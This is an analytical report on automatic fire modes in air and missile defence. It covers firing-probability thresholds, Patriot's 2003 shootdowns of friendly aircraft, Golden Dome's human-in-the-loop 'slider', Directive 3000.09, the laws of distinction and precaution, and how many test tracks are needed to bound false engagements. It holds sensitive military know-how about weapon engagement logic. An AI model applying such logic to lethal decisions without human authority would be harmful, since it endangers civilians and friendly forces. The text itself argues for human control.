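| Equal | 50% | A small drone that may belong to a friendly unit, heading for a lightly manned post |
| Ten times | 91% | An aircraft-like track in closed airspace, where a friendly aircraft may have strayed |
| One hundred times | 99% | An aircraft-like track near an airline route |

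The cases are only illustrations, but they show why one setting cannot suit every threat. Nothing with passengers on board flies like a ballistic missile, so if such a track turns out to be harmless, it is probably debris or a radar fault, and the defenders have only wasted an interceptor. If it is real and they hold fire, a warhead lands on the target. This difference in harm favours a low threshold for firing. An aircraft-like track may be an airliner with 200 people on board, and shooting that down would often do more harm than a single attacking aircraft could. Such tracks therefore need the highest probability before firing, but they are also harder to identify, so the software is least likely to reach it.

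The interceptor that shot down the F-18 in 2003 had been fired at a false ballistic track. Its seeker found no missile and locked on to the aircraft instead. Firing at a doubtful ballistic track is therefore low-risk only when no friendly or civilian aircraft is near the interceptor's path.

This helps explain Hawley's account of Patriot. Safeguard's designers expected it to be used in a nuclear war, when a missile that got through could destroy a city or a missile base, and stopping it would have mattered more than almost anything else. Patriot used the same logic among friendly aircraft, where its tolerance for false engagements was too high. Better software could have made the labels more accurate, but someone would still have had to raise the threshold.

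Holding fire can also be a serious mistake. In January 2024 an attack drone approached Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, when a friendly drone was due back. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) cites the attack as a failure to tell one object from another. It may also have been a case for a lower threshold for firing. If the only two possibilities were a hostile drone and a friendly one with nobody on board, shooting down the wrong one would have lost only equipment. A crew trained to be careful with aircraft might easily apply the same caution to a track that did not warrant it.

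The formula needs adjusting when the interceptor is better at hitting one kind of target than another. If it hits a missile 70% of the time and an airliner 90% of the time, the threshold rises from 91% to about 93%.

The option to wait calls for a larger adjustment. Suppose that a track is 92% likely to be hostile and the threshold is 91%. If the harm from a leaker counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.80 from firing now and 0.92 from never firing, so firing is slightly better. But if ten more seconds would reveal what the object is, and an interceptor could still reach it in time, waiting reduces the expected harm almost to zero. The threshold therefore applies at the last useful moment for a shot. Before then, an automatic mode should fire only at tracks well above the threshold. The crew may lose its chance of a second shot by waiting, which is a good reason to fire early at a nearly certain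 ballistic missile but a poor one if the target is a doubtful aircraft.

The same reasoning supports automating first the responses that do little harm if made by mistake. The Ship Self-Defense System, which links Phalanx with a ship's other defences, can either recommend an engagement to an operator or act by itself. According to the naval training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, in automatic mode it can fire weapons, jam the missile's radar, launch decoys or do several of these together. Launching a decoy in response to an airliner does very little harm. Designers could let software launch decoys even when the probability of a real threat is low, but require a much higher probability, or a person's approval, before it fires a missile.

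### Changing modes during a battle

Switching on an automatic mode delegates engagement authority to software, so only someone who holds that authority and has permission to delegate it should be able to order the change. In practice, the operator at the console may be able to make the change in a moment, even though someone several levels higher holds the authority.

After the second of two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time, and says it effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles in that phase of the war, so the rule was never tested against them. A narrower rule could have required Air Force permission only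 for firing at aircraft and let the batteries decide when to fire at ballistic missiles.

Commanders should also decide beforehand which signs justify switching to automatic mode, because discussing it during a raid would use up much of the time that the mode is meant to save. The clearest sign is a raid with more missiles than the crew can approve in time. In the ship example, that means more than seven subsonic missiles arriving together, or more than two supersonic ones. A satellite warning of launches, the loss of a long-range radar or an order closing the airspace to civilian traffic would each strengthen the case for switching.

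An enemy can also learn which signs trigger automatic mode. If eight fast tracks are enough, eight cheap decoys could trigger it while friendly aircraft are returning to base, or make the battery waste its interceptors before the real attack. Requiring two unrelated signs, such as a large raid and a confirmed closure of the airspace, makes this harder. But then an attack on an open airport will never meet the conditions, which is probably right for aircraft-like tracks and wrong for ballistic missiles. The limits on target type can account for that difference.

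If automatic mode depends on a single threshold of eight tracks, a count that hovers around eight could switch it on and off every few seconds, and the crew would soon be unsure whether they or the software controlled firing. Engineers usually deal with this by setting separate thresholds, such as switching on at eight tracks and off at three. A commander could also let software suggest the switch into automatic mode but leave the order to a person. Switching back is less risky, so there is a good argument for letting anyone in the control van do it.

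Turning automatic mode off stops new shots but not necessarily those already in the air. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor, but how useful that is depends on the flight time. At 900 metres per second, an interceptor takes 50 seconds to reach a target 45 km away, which is long enough to notice a mistake, but just over two seconds to reach one 2 km away. A Phalanx operator cannot call back shells at all. With short-range weapons, a person therefore has to prevent a false engagement before the first shot.

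Crews sometimes add their own safeguards. After Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each track. But with the system still in automatic mode, a routine order to bring launchers to ready was in effect an order to fire. A battalion officer gave that order intending only to prepare, and Patriot attacked the F-18. The safeguard failed because it depended on everyone remembering that the system was in automatic mode. A safer design would return the battery to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher comes off standby, so that firing would still require a separate decision.

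### Golden Dome and the moving slider

The United States plans to change modes on a much larger scale with Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein, who manages the programme, told an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September 2026 that its command and control system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and rely increasingly on automation as the threat accelerated. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that other senior military leaders also see a key role for AI in the system.

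Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome and write partly from the industry's point of view, accept this description but object that it "describes a slider without deciding who moves it". Somebody has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system then handles by itself, and which it must refuse. They want lawmakers and commanders to settle these questions through law and doctrine, as they did for nuclear weapons, instead of leaving them to software engineers.

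They also argue that with space-based interceptors there is no time for a human to decide on each shot. Such an interceptor can hit a missile only while the missile's engine is burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit has brought it within range. In a large attack, there could be hundreds of missiles, each within reach of several interceptors, and some apparent launches would be decoys or debris. The defence would have seconds to assign interceptors to missiles.

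The earlier formula suggests that Gopalaswamy and Dant are right to rule out a human decision on each shot, though this does not rule out every human decision after launch. If a missile burns for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect it and establish a track, and the interceptor takes 120 seconds to arrive, people have 15 seconds to decide. That is enough for one ten-second approval. They could not approve hundreds of shots, but one officer might be able to confirm that an attack is under way and authorise the whole defence to fire.

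Fifteen seconds is a serious problem for Guetlein's plan, though. If the system is fully human-in-the-loop in peacetime, it will still be in that mode when a surprise attack begins. The space-based interceptors would then be useful only if someone moved the slider before the first launch or within seconds of it. The plan works best in a crisis that builds over days. Ground-based interceptors can hit a long-range missile later in its half-hour flight, which gives people more time, so Golden Dome may need a separate slider for each layer. US Northern Command has activated Joint Task Force Gold as the shield's operational arm, according to Air University's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say*. Its commander would be an obvious choice to control the sliders, if national leaders delegated the authority.

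Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest Israel's Home Front Command as a model. It can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection, with no human in the chain, because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. That preparation is worth copying, but a false alarm does far less harm than a mistaken shot. A false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, so the threshold for sounding one can be low. A mistaken shot from orbit could destroy another country's satellite launcher or a rocket with astronauts on board, and a nuclear power might treat it as an attack. Golden Dome also has no record of thousands of real launches to learn from. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that its first large tests were mainly about validating the software and the links between sensors and weapons.

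A rule allowing automatic fire only when satellites detect many launches at once would suit the space-based layer particularly well. A single rocket rising from a known spaceport is probably not an attack, and an officer has just enough time to judge it. Hundreds rising together from missile fields are almost certainly hostile, and no officer could approve the shots one by one. However, a software fault could falsely show hundreds of launches, so the rule would need to require confirmation from a second, independent set of sensors, which would use up some of the 15 seconds.

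## Why full automation departs from current concepts of operations

In their 2021 report, Cruz and colleagues state in one sentence that a fully automatic setting "differs entirely from current CONOPS" (concepts of operations). They then concentrate on semi-automatic settings and never compare full automation with an actual concept of operations. The claim is a strong one, because the forces it describes had owned weapons with automatic modes for decades.

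The claim that full automation departs from current concepts of operations makes more sense under the paper's own definitions, which reserve "AI" for software that learns from data. According to the paper, air and missile defence currently takes place without such software. A battery in which learned software ran the whole engagement would have been new. But if software that follows fixed rules also counts as AI, the claim is too broad, because Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx can all fire without a person approving each shot.

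One of the report's scenarios shows that AI software can conflict with a crew's concept of operations even when people make the decisions. A crew facing a ballistic missile distrusts the AI's recommendation and follows its own concept of operations instead. The resulting hazards include a slow response and an interceptor aimed at the wrong object. The report's remedies include updating the crew's concept regularly, starting before deployment. If a force installs new software but keeps the old concept, its crews may ignore the software.

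### What current concepts take for granted

Current concepts assume that a named person holds engagement authority. US commanders can delegate it for certain threats, places or times. According to Verney and Vinçotte, NATO's procedures also let command centres hand some air defence tasks to the crew of an AWACS radar aircraft, or even to a fighter crew. Delegation is therefore routine, but always to people, whom the commander can question, correct by radio or replace. Software can accept a new restriction mid-battle only if someone has built a setting for it.

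NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe is responsible for the alliance's integrated air and missile defence, but each government decides for itself whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner over its own territory, and their laws differ. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down an airliner carrying innocent passengers, even to stop hijackers from using it as a weapon. An automatic mode that covered aircraft across the alliance would need different rules on either side of some borders.

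Current concepts also assume that a person has identified the target, to a standard that the commander can relax during a mass attack. A crew may notice that the attack seems to have ended and ask whether the relaxed standard still applies. An automatic mode will keep applying the relaxed standard until a person changes the setting or a time limit expires.

US planners divide airspace into zones partly because friendly and civilian aircraft share it. In a missile engagement zone, most of the defence relies on surface-to-air missiles, and friendly aircraft normally stay out. In a joint engagement zone, fighters and missile batteries fight in the same airspace at the same time, so their crews must tell friend from foe quickly. Automatic fire suits the missile zone fairly well, but in a joint zone a single misidentification could kill a friendly pilot.

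Finally, under current concepts, one can ask who authorised a given shot and what that person knew. In an automatic mode, the last human decision may have been to switch the mode on an hour before the shot, when the target had not yet taken off. Whoever chose the mode and its limits is still answerable for that choice, but nobody judged that particular target.

### Where the departure is small and where it is large

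Automatic modes against missiles fit these assumptions better than Cruz and colleagues suggest. A captain who switches on a close-in gun is using engagement authority in advance, for a zone a few kilometres across, and remains answerable for the ship. Neither the gun's automatic mode nor Patriot's requires a new theory of command, although Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 show that an established mode can still be dangerous.

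Extending automatic fire over a wide area changes much more. If harmless aircraft are evenly spread and fly straight, a zone reaching 150 km from the battery contains 900 times as many at any moment as one reaching 5 km, and 30 times as many enter it each hour. If each aircraft that enters has the same small chance of being mislabelled and shot at, the expected number of false engagements per hour also rises thirtyfold. The larger zone is also more likely to include airline routes, other units' airspace and perhaps part of another country.

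The case for automation is often weakest for crewed aircraft. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes ten minutes to cover 150 km. Even after subtracting the interceptor's flight time, an officer usually has time to call a higher headquarters or send a fighter to look. A large raid of drones and cruise missiles could leave the officer too busy to do this, but that is a reason to automate fire against the drones and missiles and leave decisions about crewed aircraft to a person.

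Learned rules are a different kind of departure, because people must be able to tell in advance from a concept of operations what a system will do. A commander could sign one that permits fire at any track a learned classifier scores above 99% hostile and still not know which tracks will score that high.

The table applies these points to six possible uses. The last column draws on the US policy on autonomous weapons described below, and the entries marked "probably" are interpretations of that policy.

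| Automatic fire at | Fit with current concepts | Senior Pentagon review under the 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles about to hit a crewed ship | Established practice | Not required if an operator supervises |
| Ballistic missiles heading for a base | Established practice | Not required if an operator supervises |
| A drone swarm close to a base | Partial, because friendly drones may be nearby | Not required if an operator supervises |
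| Crewed aircraft across a region | Poor | Probably required |
| Missiles launched at a continent, using interceptors in orbit | No established concept | Probably required |
| Any of these, with a classifier that keeps learning in service | Poor, because the rule can change after approval | Depends on the use and on how much the software changes |

### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and later rewrote. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate,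 because the right amount of judgement varies with the situation.

The Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy does not require a human in the loop. That phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy at the time of the 2012 version, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The 2023 version has no such requirement either. Humans can therefore exercise judgement by setting the limits of an automatic mode, without approving individual shots.

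Some of the more concrete requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Its display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

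The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot's automatic mode is autonomous even though a crew supervises it, while its semi-automatic mode is semi-autonomous.

The words "specific groups" are unclear in a way that matters in air defence. Just Security cites the Pentagon's example of "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" and raises the question of what happens when a selected formation of tanks scatters before the weapons arrive. An air raid presents the same problem. An officer who approves fire at twenty drones on the screen has probably selected a specific group. If ten more appear a minute later and the software engages them under the same approval, it has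 selected those targets itself. The weapon would then have moved from one legal category to the other, though the crew might not notice any difference.

Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs this review even if its crews seldom use the autonomous one. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

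Most existing air defences avoid this process through an exemption, which covers weapons that meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises the weapon.
- It selects and engages "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
- It provides local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

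A separate exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both exemptions waive only the senior review. The rules on human judgement, testing and displays still apply. Before development and again before fielding, officials should record why the weapon qualifies for the exemption.

The exemption from the full review covers more than guns on ships, but not all air defence. It includes networked defence, so a launcher may be far from the base it protects. A shield over a whole continent would be hard to describe as local defence, so Golden Dome's interceptors in orbit would probably need the full review if they could select their own targets. Crewed aircraft are a harder case because the exemption's wording does not say how to treat them. An aircraft is equipment, but shooting it down usually kills the people inside.

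The exemption also depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. A single Shahed drone detected 30 km away takes ten minutes to arrive. It is hardly a time-critical threat and certainly not a saturation attack, but a system bought to counter saturation attacks could fire at it automatically if the crew left automatic mode on. Commanders would have to issue their own orders to prevent that.

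Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes a spokesperson saying the department cannot comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want transparent reviews and limits on the waivers that let a weapon skip them. The 2023 rewrite lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits on development, according to Breaking Defense.

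The text may soon change, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so anyone planning to rely on the exemption should check for a newer version. The memorandum requires the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and operational authorities, which suggests that named commanders will remain part of the concept.

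### Distinction and precaution

The law of armed conflict applies to defensive as well as offensive fire. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, whether "in offence or in defence". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts distinction and precaution as duties under the law of war.

Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets. An incoming missile is clearly a military target, so the difficulty is knowing whether the track is a missile. Aircraft are harder to identify, because an airliner and a bomber can look alike on radar.

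The protocol requires forces fighting in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid harming civilians. According to expert manuals on air and naval warfare, forces should do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and should call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. An automatic mode can call off such an attack only if the software can recognise that the target is civilian, or a person can see this and intervene in time.

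The law requires only feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the time available. A crew with 28 seconds can do little to verify a track. But the commander who switched on the automatic mode may have had a whole day to close the airspace, move the edge of the zone away from an airline route or warn civilian controllers. A commander who did none of this could not fairly defend a false engagement by pointing to the crew's 28 seconds. Automation moves much of the duty to take precautions to the period before the attack, when there is less excuse for neglecting it.

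These rules don't expressly require a human decision for each shot. They place duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, and the 2023 directive likewise requires those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the Geneva Conventions, has wanted new rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and limit the targets, area and duration of the others. An automatic mode restricted to missiles near a ship could probably comply with such rules, but one that used an unpredictable classifier to attack aircraft across a region probably couldn't.

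Governments have been discussing rules of this kind under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013. According to Just Security, the United Nations later said it wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but government experts were still discussing draft text in 2025. By mid-2026 the talks had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagree about how to define the weapons. Until they agree on more specific rules, an air defence commander has to work from the general duties of distinction and precaution.

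### Whether to rewrite the concepts

Some people think current concepts of operations have to change because they no longer suit the attacks that defenders face. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people cannot handle the volume of data and the pace of decisions in a war of massed drones. They report that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, and they warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They want US forces to experiment with autonomy in training and exercises now, and to develop doctrine alongside the software instead of years later.

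The argument for experimenting is good, and an exercise is a much better place than a war to discover that a concept doesn't work. The evidence for removing human decisions from air defence is weaker. Bondar and Mande write mainly about drones that attack, and a monthly total does not show how many threats a single crew faced at once. They say that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but also that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Ukraine's Delta software, which they admire, mainly gives users a shared picture of the battle and coordinates their drones. Its example supports better advice and better networks at least as much as automatic fire.

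Their main proposal would tighten the policy in one respect, by counting software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets through other equipment. Pentagon officials could then no longer review each launcher without also reviewing the program that commands them all. This would suit air defence, since a networked system may choose the target in one place and fire from another.

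Others hold that responsibility for killing requires a human decision, though they disagree about which decision. On the strictest view, a person must judge each target, because otherwise nobody has considered whether that particular aircraft should be shot down. On a looser view, a commander can take responsibility for a rule and everything done under it. Verney and Vinçotte lean towards the looser view. They insist that responsibility ultimately rests with people, but see no evident ethical problem in supervised AI if it is reliable and a person can veto its choices.

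The US Senate Armed Services Committee also chose something close to the looser view in its draft defence bill of June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, a fallback to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each targeting decision. These requirements would not make a human approve every shot, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Congress may still change the text.

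The looser view, that a commander can authorise automatic fire in advance, is persuasive for missiles. A commander who authorises automatic fire at ballistic missiles for an hour can foresee fairly well what the system will shoot at, and nobody is on board the target. The view is much less persuasive for aircraft, because important facts, such as a failed transponder or a lost pilot, often emerge only during the engagement. With learned software, the commander may not be able to foresee the targets at all. Blaming the commander afterwards would not show that anyone had made a sound decision. Requiring a human decision for each shot protects people only if the officer has a real chance to disagree.

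The same vagueness affects agreements with AI companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disputed, among other things, the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Such a dispute can depend heavily on definitions. Under the Pentagon's definition, for example, Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, but another definition might exclude it because a crew can stop it. In his June memorandum, President Trump also ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's objections would then have to be settled in the contract, before a battery relied on the software.

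Pressure to act faster is growing. In a memo of 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo covers approvals for people to buy and use these weapons, not permission for software to fire them, but it creates a record of the risks of delay. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would document the harm that acting can cause. Officials rewriting a concept of operations would need both records, because a record of delays alone will nearly always favour more automation.

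## Testing an automatic setting before it is trusted

A force can build a record of failures and near misses only after it puts a system into service. Before that, testers have to show that the software fires at threats in time and holds fire on everything else. Holding fire is harder to demonstrate because a reasonably good system will shoot at friendly aircraft so rarely that an ordinary test never reveals the error. US policy requires testing even for automatic weapons that are exempt from senior review, but a commander still has to judge how much testing is enough.

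### Four kinds of failure

Cruz and colleagues looked for ways AI could fail in air defence before anyone had built it into the whole engagement. They listed 30 safety concerns, from detecting a threat to judging whether the interceptor had hit it, and sorted the causes into four kinds. They then worked through three scenarios and found 29 ways the AI could fail, some with more than one kind of cause.

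| Kind of failure | Example | Failures involving it, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | A launcher breaks down, or a recommendation arrives too late | 19 |
| AI programming | The software labels a hostile drone harmless | 15 |
| Human-machine interaction | The crew misread the display or distrust the advice | 8 |
| Adversarial attack | An enemy hacks the network or tricks the classifier | 2 |

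In one scenario, the crew distrust the AI's advice during a ballistic missile attack. The advice goes out of date while they decide whether to follow it or their own procedures. The team proposes regular training and a time limit, after which the software must recalculate and alert the crew again.

In the scenario about poor training data, the destroyer's software has been trained only on harmless drone swarms and ignores one that attacks. The enemy may have caused this by flying harmless swarms past the ship until the software learned to ignore them. Poor data could also lead the ship to fire on harmless drones and provoke a real attack. The remedies are monthly data updates, backups and better algorithms.

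In the remaining scenario, two AI systems contradict each other. Bombers have launched cruise missiles at an airfield from beyond the range of its radars. Software at a higher headquarters recommends targeting the bombers, while the software defending the airfield targets the missiles. Nobody has programmed the higher system to handle a refusal, so a threat may get through. The team wants the services to agree on how their systems should settle such disagreements, and to keep checking that each new system works with the others.

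Cruz and colleagues tested none of these remedies, and some are too vague to test. For example, their appendix lists "programming" as the remedy for 18 risks, but a tester needs a specific requirement to check, such as that the software recalculates within five seconds.

The team also calls the risks "unquantifiable" at this stage and rates them by judgement, sometimes inconsistently. It rates the probability of the conflict between the two AI systems as "low" in one passage and "medium-high" in another. Only two of the 29 failures are adversarial, which looks far too few for a weapon that enemies will study. No scenario has the software shooting at an aircraft with people on board, which is the mistake that matters most in an automatic setting.

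The analysis is more useful for suggesting test cases than for estimating risk. Testers could show the software a month of harmless swarms and then a hostile one, or give it an order that contradicts its own plan, and see what it does.

### How many tracks a test needs

Suppose that the software wrongly fires on a friendly track with probability p, where "friendly" includes airliners and anything else it should leave alone. If the tracks are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a false engagement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk that luck has fooled them, so they look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

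(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an automatic setting engages none of n friendly tracks in testing, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of false engagement is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 friendly tracks with no false engagements.

Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a force that sees 1,000 friendly tracks a day would fire on one every ten days on average.

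| Friendly tracks without a mistake | Rate the test can rule out | What could still happen at 1,000 tracks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Above 1 in 333 | Three false engagements a day |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | One every 10 days |
| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | One every 100 days |
| 1.1 million | Above 1 in 367,000 | One a year |

The last column gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show whether it is. To show that false engagements happen less than once a year, a force that relied on its own traffic would have to watch the software for three years without seeing one.

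Small tests are easy to pass. A system that falsely engages 1 in 10,000 tracks would get through a 1,000-track test without a mistake about 90% of the time. If testers see one false engagement, they need about 47,000 tracks in total to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, compared with 30,000 if they see none.

If the crew limited automatic mode to half an hour a day and traffic were spread evenly, the software would have authority over about 21 friendly tracks a day. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, it would falsely engage one about every 16 months. Whether even that is acceptable depends on how much worse a false engagement is than letting an attacking missile or aircraft through.

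A short test can't show whether the software makes fewer such mistakes than a crew, because both make them too rarely for the test to measure their rates.

### Peacetime tracks and wartime tracks

The 3/n rule assumes that the test tracks are independent and resemble those the system will encounter in war, but both assumptions are doubtful.

Suppose testers collect their 30,000 tracks over 30 days, and the software has a fault that appears only in certain weather. All the tracks from one day share that day's weather, so for this fault the sample is 30 days, not 30,000 tracks. Thirty days without a failure rule out only a fault that appears on more than about one day in ten.

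The mix of traffic can matter even more. In peacetime most aircraft answer identification signals and keep to their routes. In war, some will have damaged transponders, others will have turned them off, and jamming may hide the replies of the rest. If only 300 of the 30,000 test tracks gave no reply, a test with no false engagements among them supports a limit of only 1 in 100 for such aircraft. If 200 of the 1,000 friendly tracks each day in a war gave no reply, the test would not rule out two false engagements a day, even though the limit for all test tracks together was 1 in 10,000.

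Testers can partly solve this problem by collecting more of the hard cases and reporting each group separately. With 3,000 tracks that give no reply, the limit for that group falls to 1 in 1,000, or one false engagement every five days in the same war. That is still a lot, and would be a good reason to keep such tracks out of the automatic mode.

An enemy can also change its behaviour deliberately. In an example from Cruz and colleagues, software trained on many harmless launches from an enemy's known test range may misjudge a launch from there when war begins. Engineers call this concept drift, in which the relationship between the software's inputs and the correct answers changes after training.

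The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) makes a similar argument in *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025). It wants developers to test military AI in real-world conditions as well as in laboratories, because spoofing and degraded data can cause failures that a human supervisor will not catch. The article reports no tests of its own, but the argument applies to air defence, where a person who sees the same spoofed track as the software has little chance of correcting the error.

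### When the software changes

Retraining adjusts numbers throughout a model, so a change meant to help it recognise a new drone can also alter how it labels airliners. Strictly speaking, the 30,000 tracks that the old version passed are evidence only about that version, so the count for the new one starts again at zero.

Engineers should run the new version on the stored tracks, which takes a few hours. But if they used any of those tracks to retrain it, a perfect score may only mean that it has memorised the correct answers for those tracks. Even without such retraining, repeated testing on the same tracks weakens the evidence, because engineers tend to keep the changes that raise the score. They therefore also need to test it on some tracks that nobody on the development team has seen.

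This conflicts with the remedy for poor training data, because Cruz and colleagues want updates at least monthly. A force that sees 1,000 friendly tracks a day takes 30 days to collect 30,000 new ones, so it would finish testing each version just as the next one arrived. They also recommend testing updates before installation and want a Pentagon-wide directive on testing new code and monitoring AI in service. They don't say how to fit the testing into a month.

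When an update is urgent, one option is to let the new version advise the crew while the old one keeps control of automatic fire. The old version may not recognise the enemy's newest drone, so the crew would have to approve shots at it themselves until the new version had passed its tests. That takes time during an attack, but it avoids giving untested software the authority to fire.

### Four ways to test

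Testers can get their tracks from a simulator, from recordings of real battles, from live traffic or from a firing range. Each leaves out something the others can supply.

| Method | Number of tracks | Best for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Millions | Attacks that nobody has yet made | Omits whatever its designers did not think of |
| Replay of recorded battles | As many as someone recorded | Real clutter and confusion, comparing software versions | Nothing in the recording can react |
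| Silent running beside a crew | All current traffic | False alarms on real friendly aircraft | Few or no attacks in peacetime |
| Live firing | Usually a few dozen shots at most | Whether radar, software, launcher and interceptor work together | Too few shots, and no airliners |

Simulation is the only practical way to test the software on a million tracks quickly, and the only safe way to rehearse a raid of hundreds of missiles over a busy airport. But its results can mislead. Jones and colleagues simulated one hostile missile and no other aircraft, so even a million runs would have contained nothing to engage by mistake. A better simulator would include friendly aircraft, but if its designers and the software's developers make the same assumptions about how lost pilots behave, the software will do well in tests even if those assumptions are wrong.

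Replay feeds recorded radar data into the software as if the battle were happening now. Recent wars have produced plenty of suitable data. In 2026 testimony to Congress, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said Iran's April 2024 attack involved more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 drones and 30 cruise missiles, and its October 2024 attack involved more than 200 ballistic missiles. Recordings of those attacks would be a good test of whether software spots threats in time. They would be less useful for testing whether it avoids false engagements unless they also contained many friendly aircraft.

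A recording can't change in response to the software, so if the software would have fired earlier than the real crew or pointed the radar somewhere else, nobody knows what would have happened next. Testers also need to know what each track really was. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row, and according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, the base detected them but could not establish their intent. Without another source identifying those drones, testers couldn't score the software's labels for them.

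In silent running, the software receives live data and records when it would have fired, but has no connection to the launchers. The crew carry on as usual. Testers can investigate any disagreement between the software and the crew, and sometimes the crew will turn out to be wrong. Silent running is probably the best source of evidence on false engagements, because the friendly aircraft are real and nobody is in danger. Testers can also record how close each friendly track came to triggering a shot. If the software would fire at a score of 99% and several airliners have scored 95%, testers are warned long before the first false engagement.

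Running the software silently in peacetime, without letting it fire, won't show how it copes with a raid, so a force at war should continue the silent running during real attacks. Silent running also won't show how the crew behave once the software can fire.

Live firing tests equipment that testers using the other methods assume will work, such as the interceptor and the data link to the launcher. But the samples are tiny, and even 20 hits from 20 shots would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Range controllers also keep civilian aircraft well away, so the software has little opportunity to make the worst mistake, which is to fire at a friendly or civilian aircraft. Testers could partly address this by flying friendly drones through the area and checking that the system does not fire at them.

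Cruz and colleagues cite Project Convergence, an Army exercise in September 2020, as an example of live fire building confidence in AI. They report that AI helped to identify, track and destroy incoming aerial threats with a 98% success rate. This suggests that few threats would get through, but the rate does not measure how often the system would fire at aircraft that are not threats.

A sensible order would be to use simulation and replay to find faults cheaply, then run the surviving version silently for months and use live firing to check the links. Commanders could then allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles first, where friendly traffic is least likely to cause classification errors, and extend it to other targets only as evidence for them builds up.

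### The 2026 Golden Dome tests

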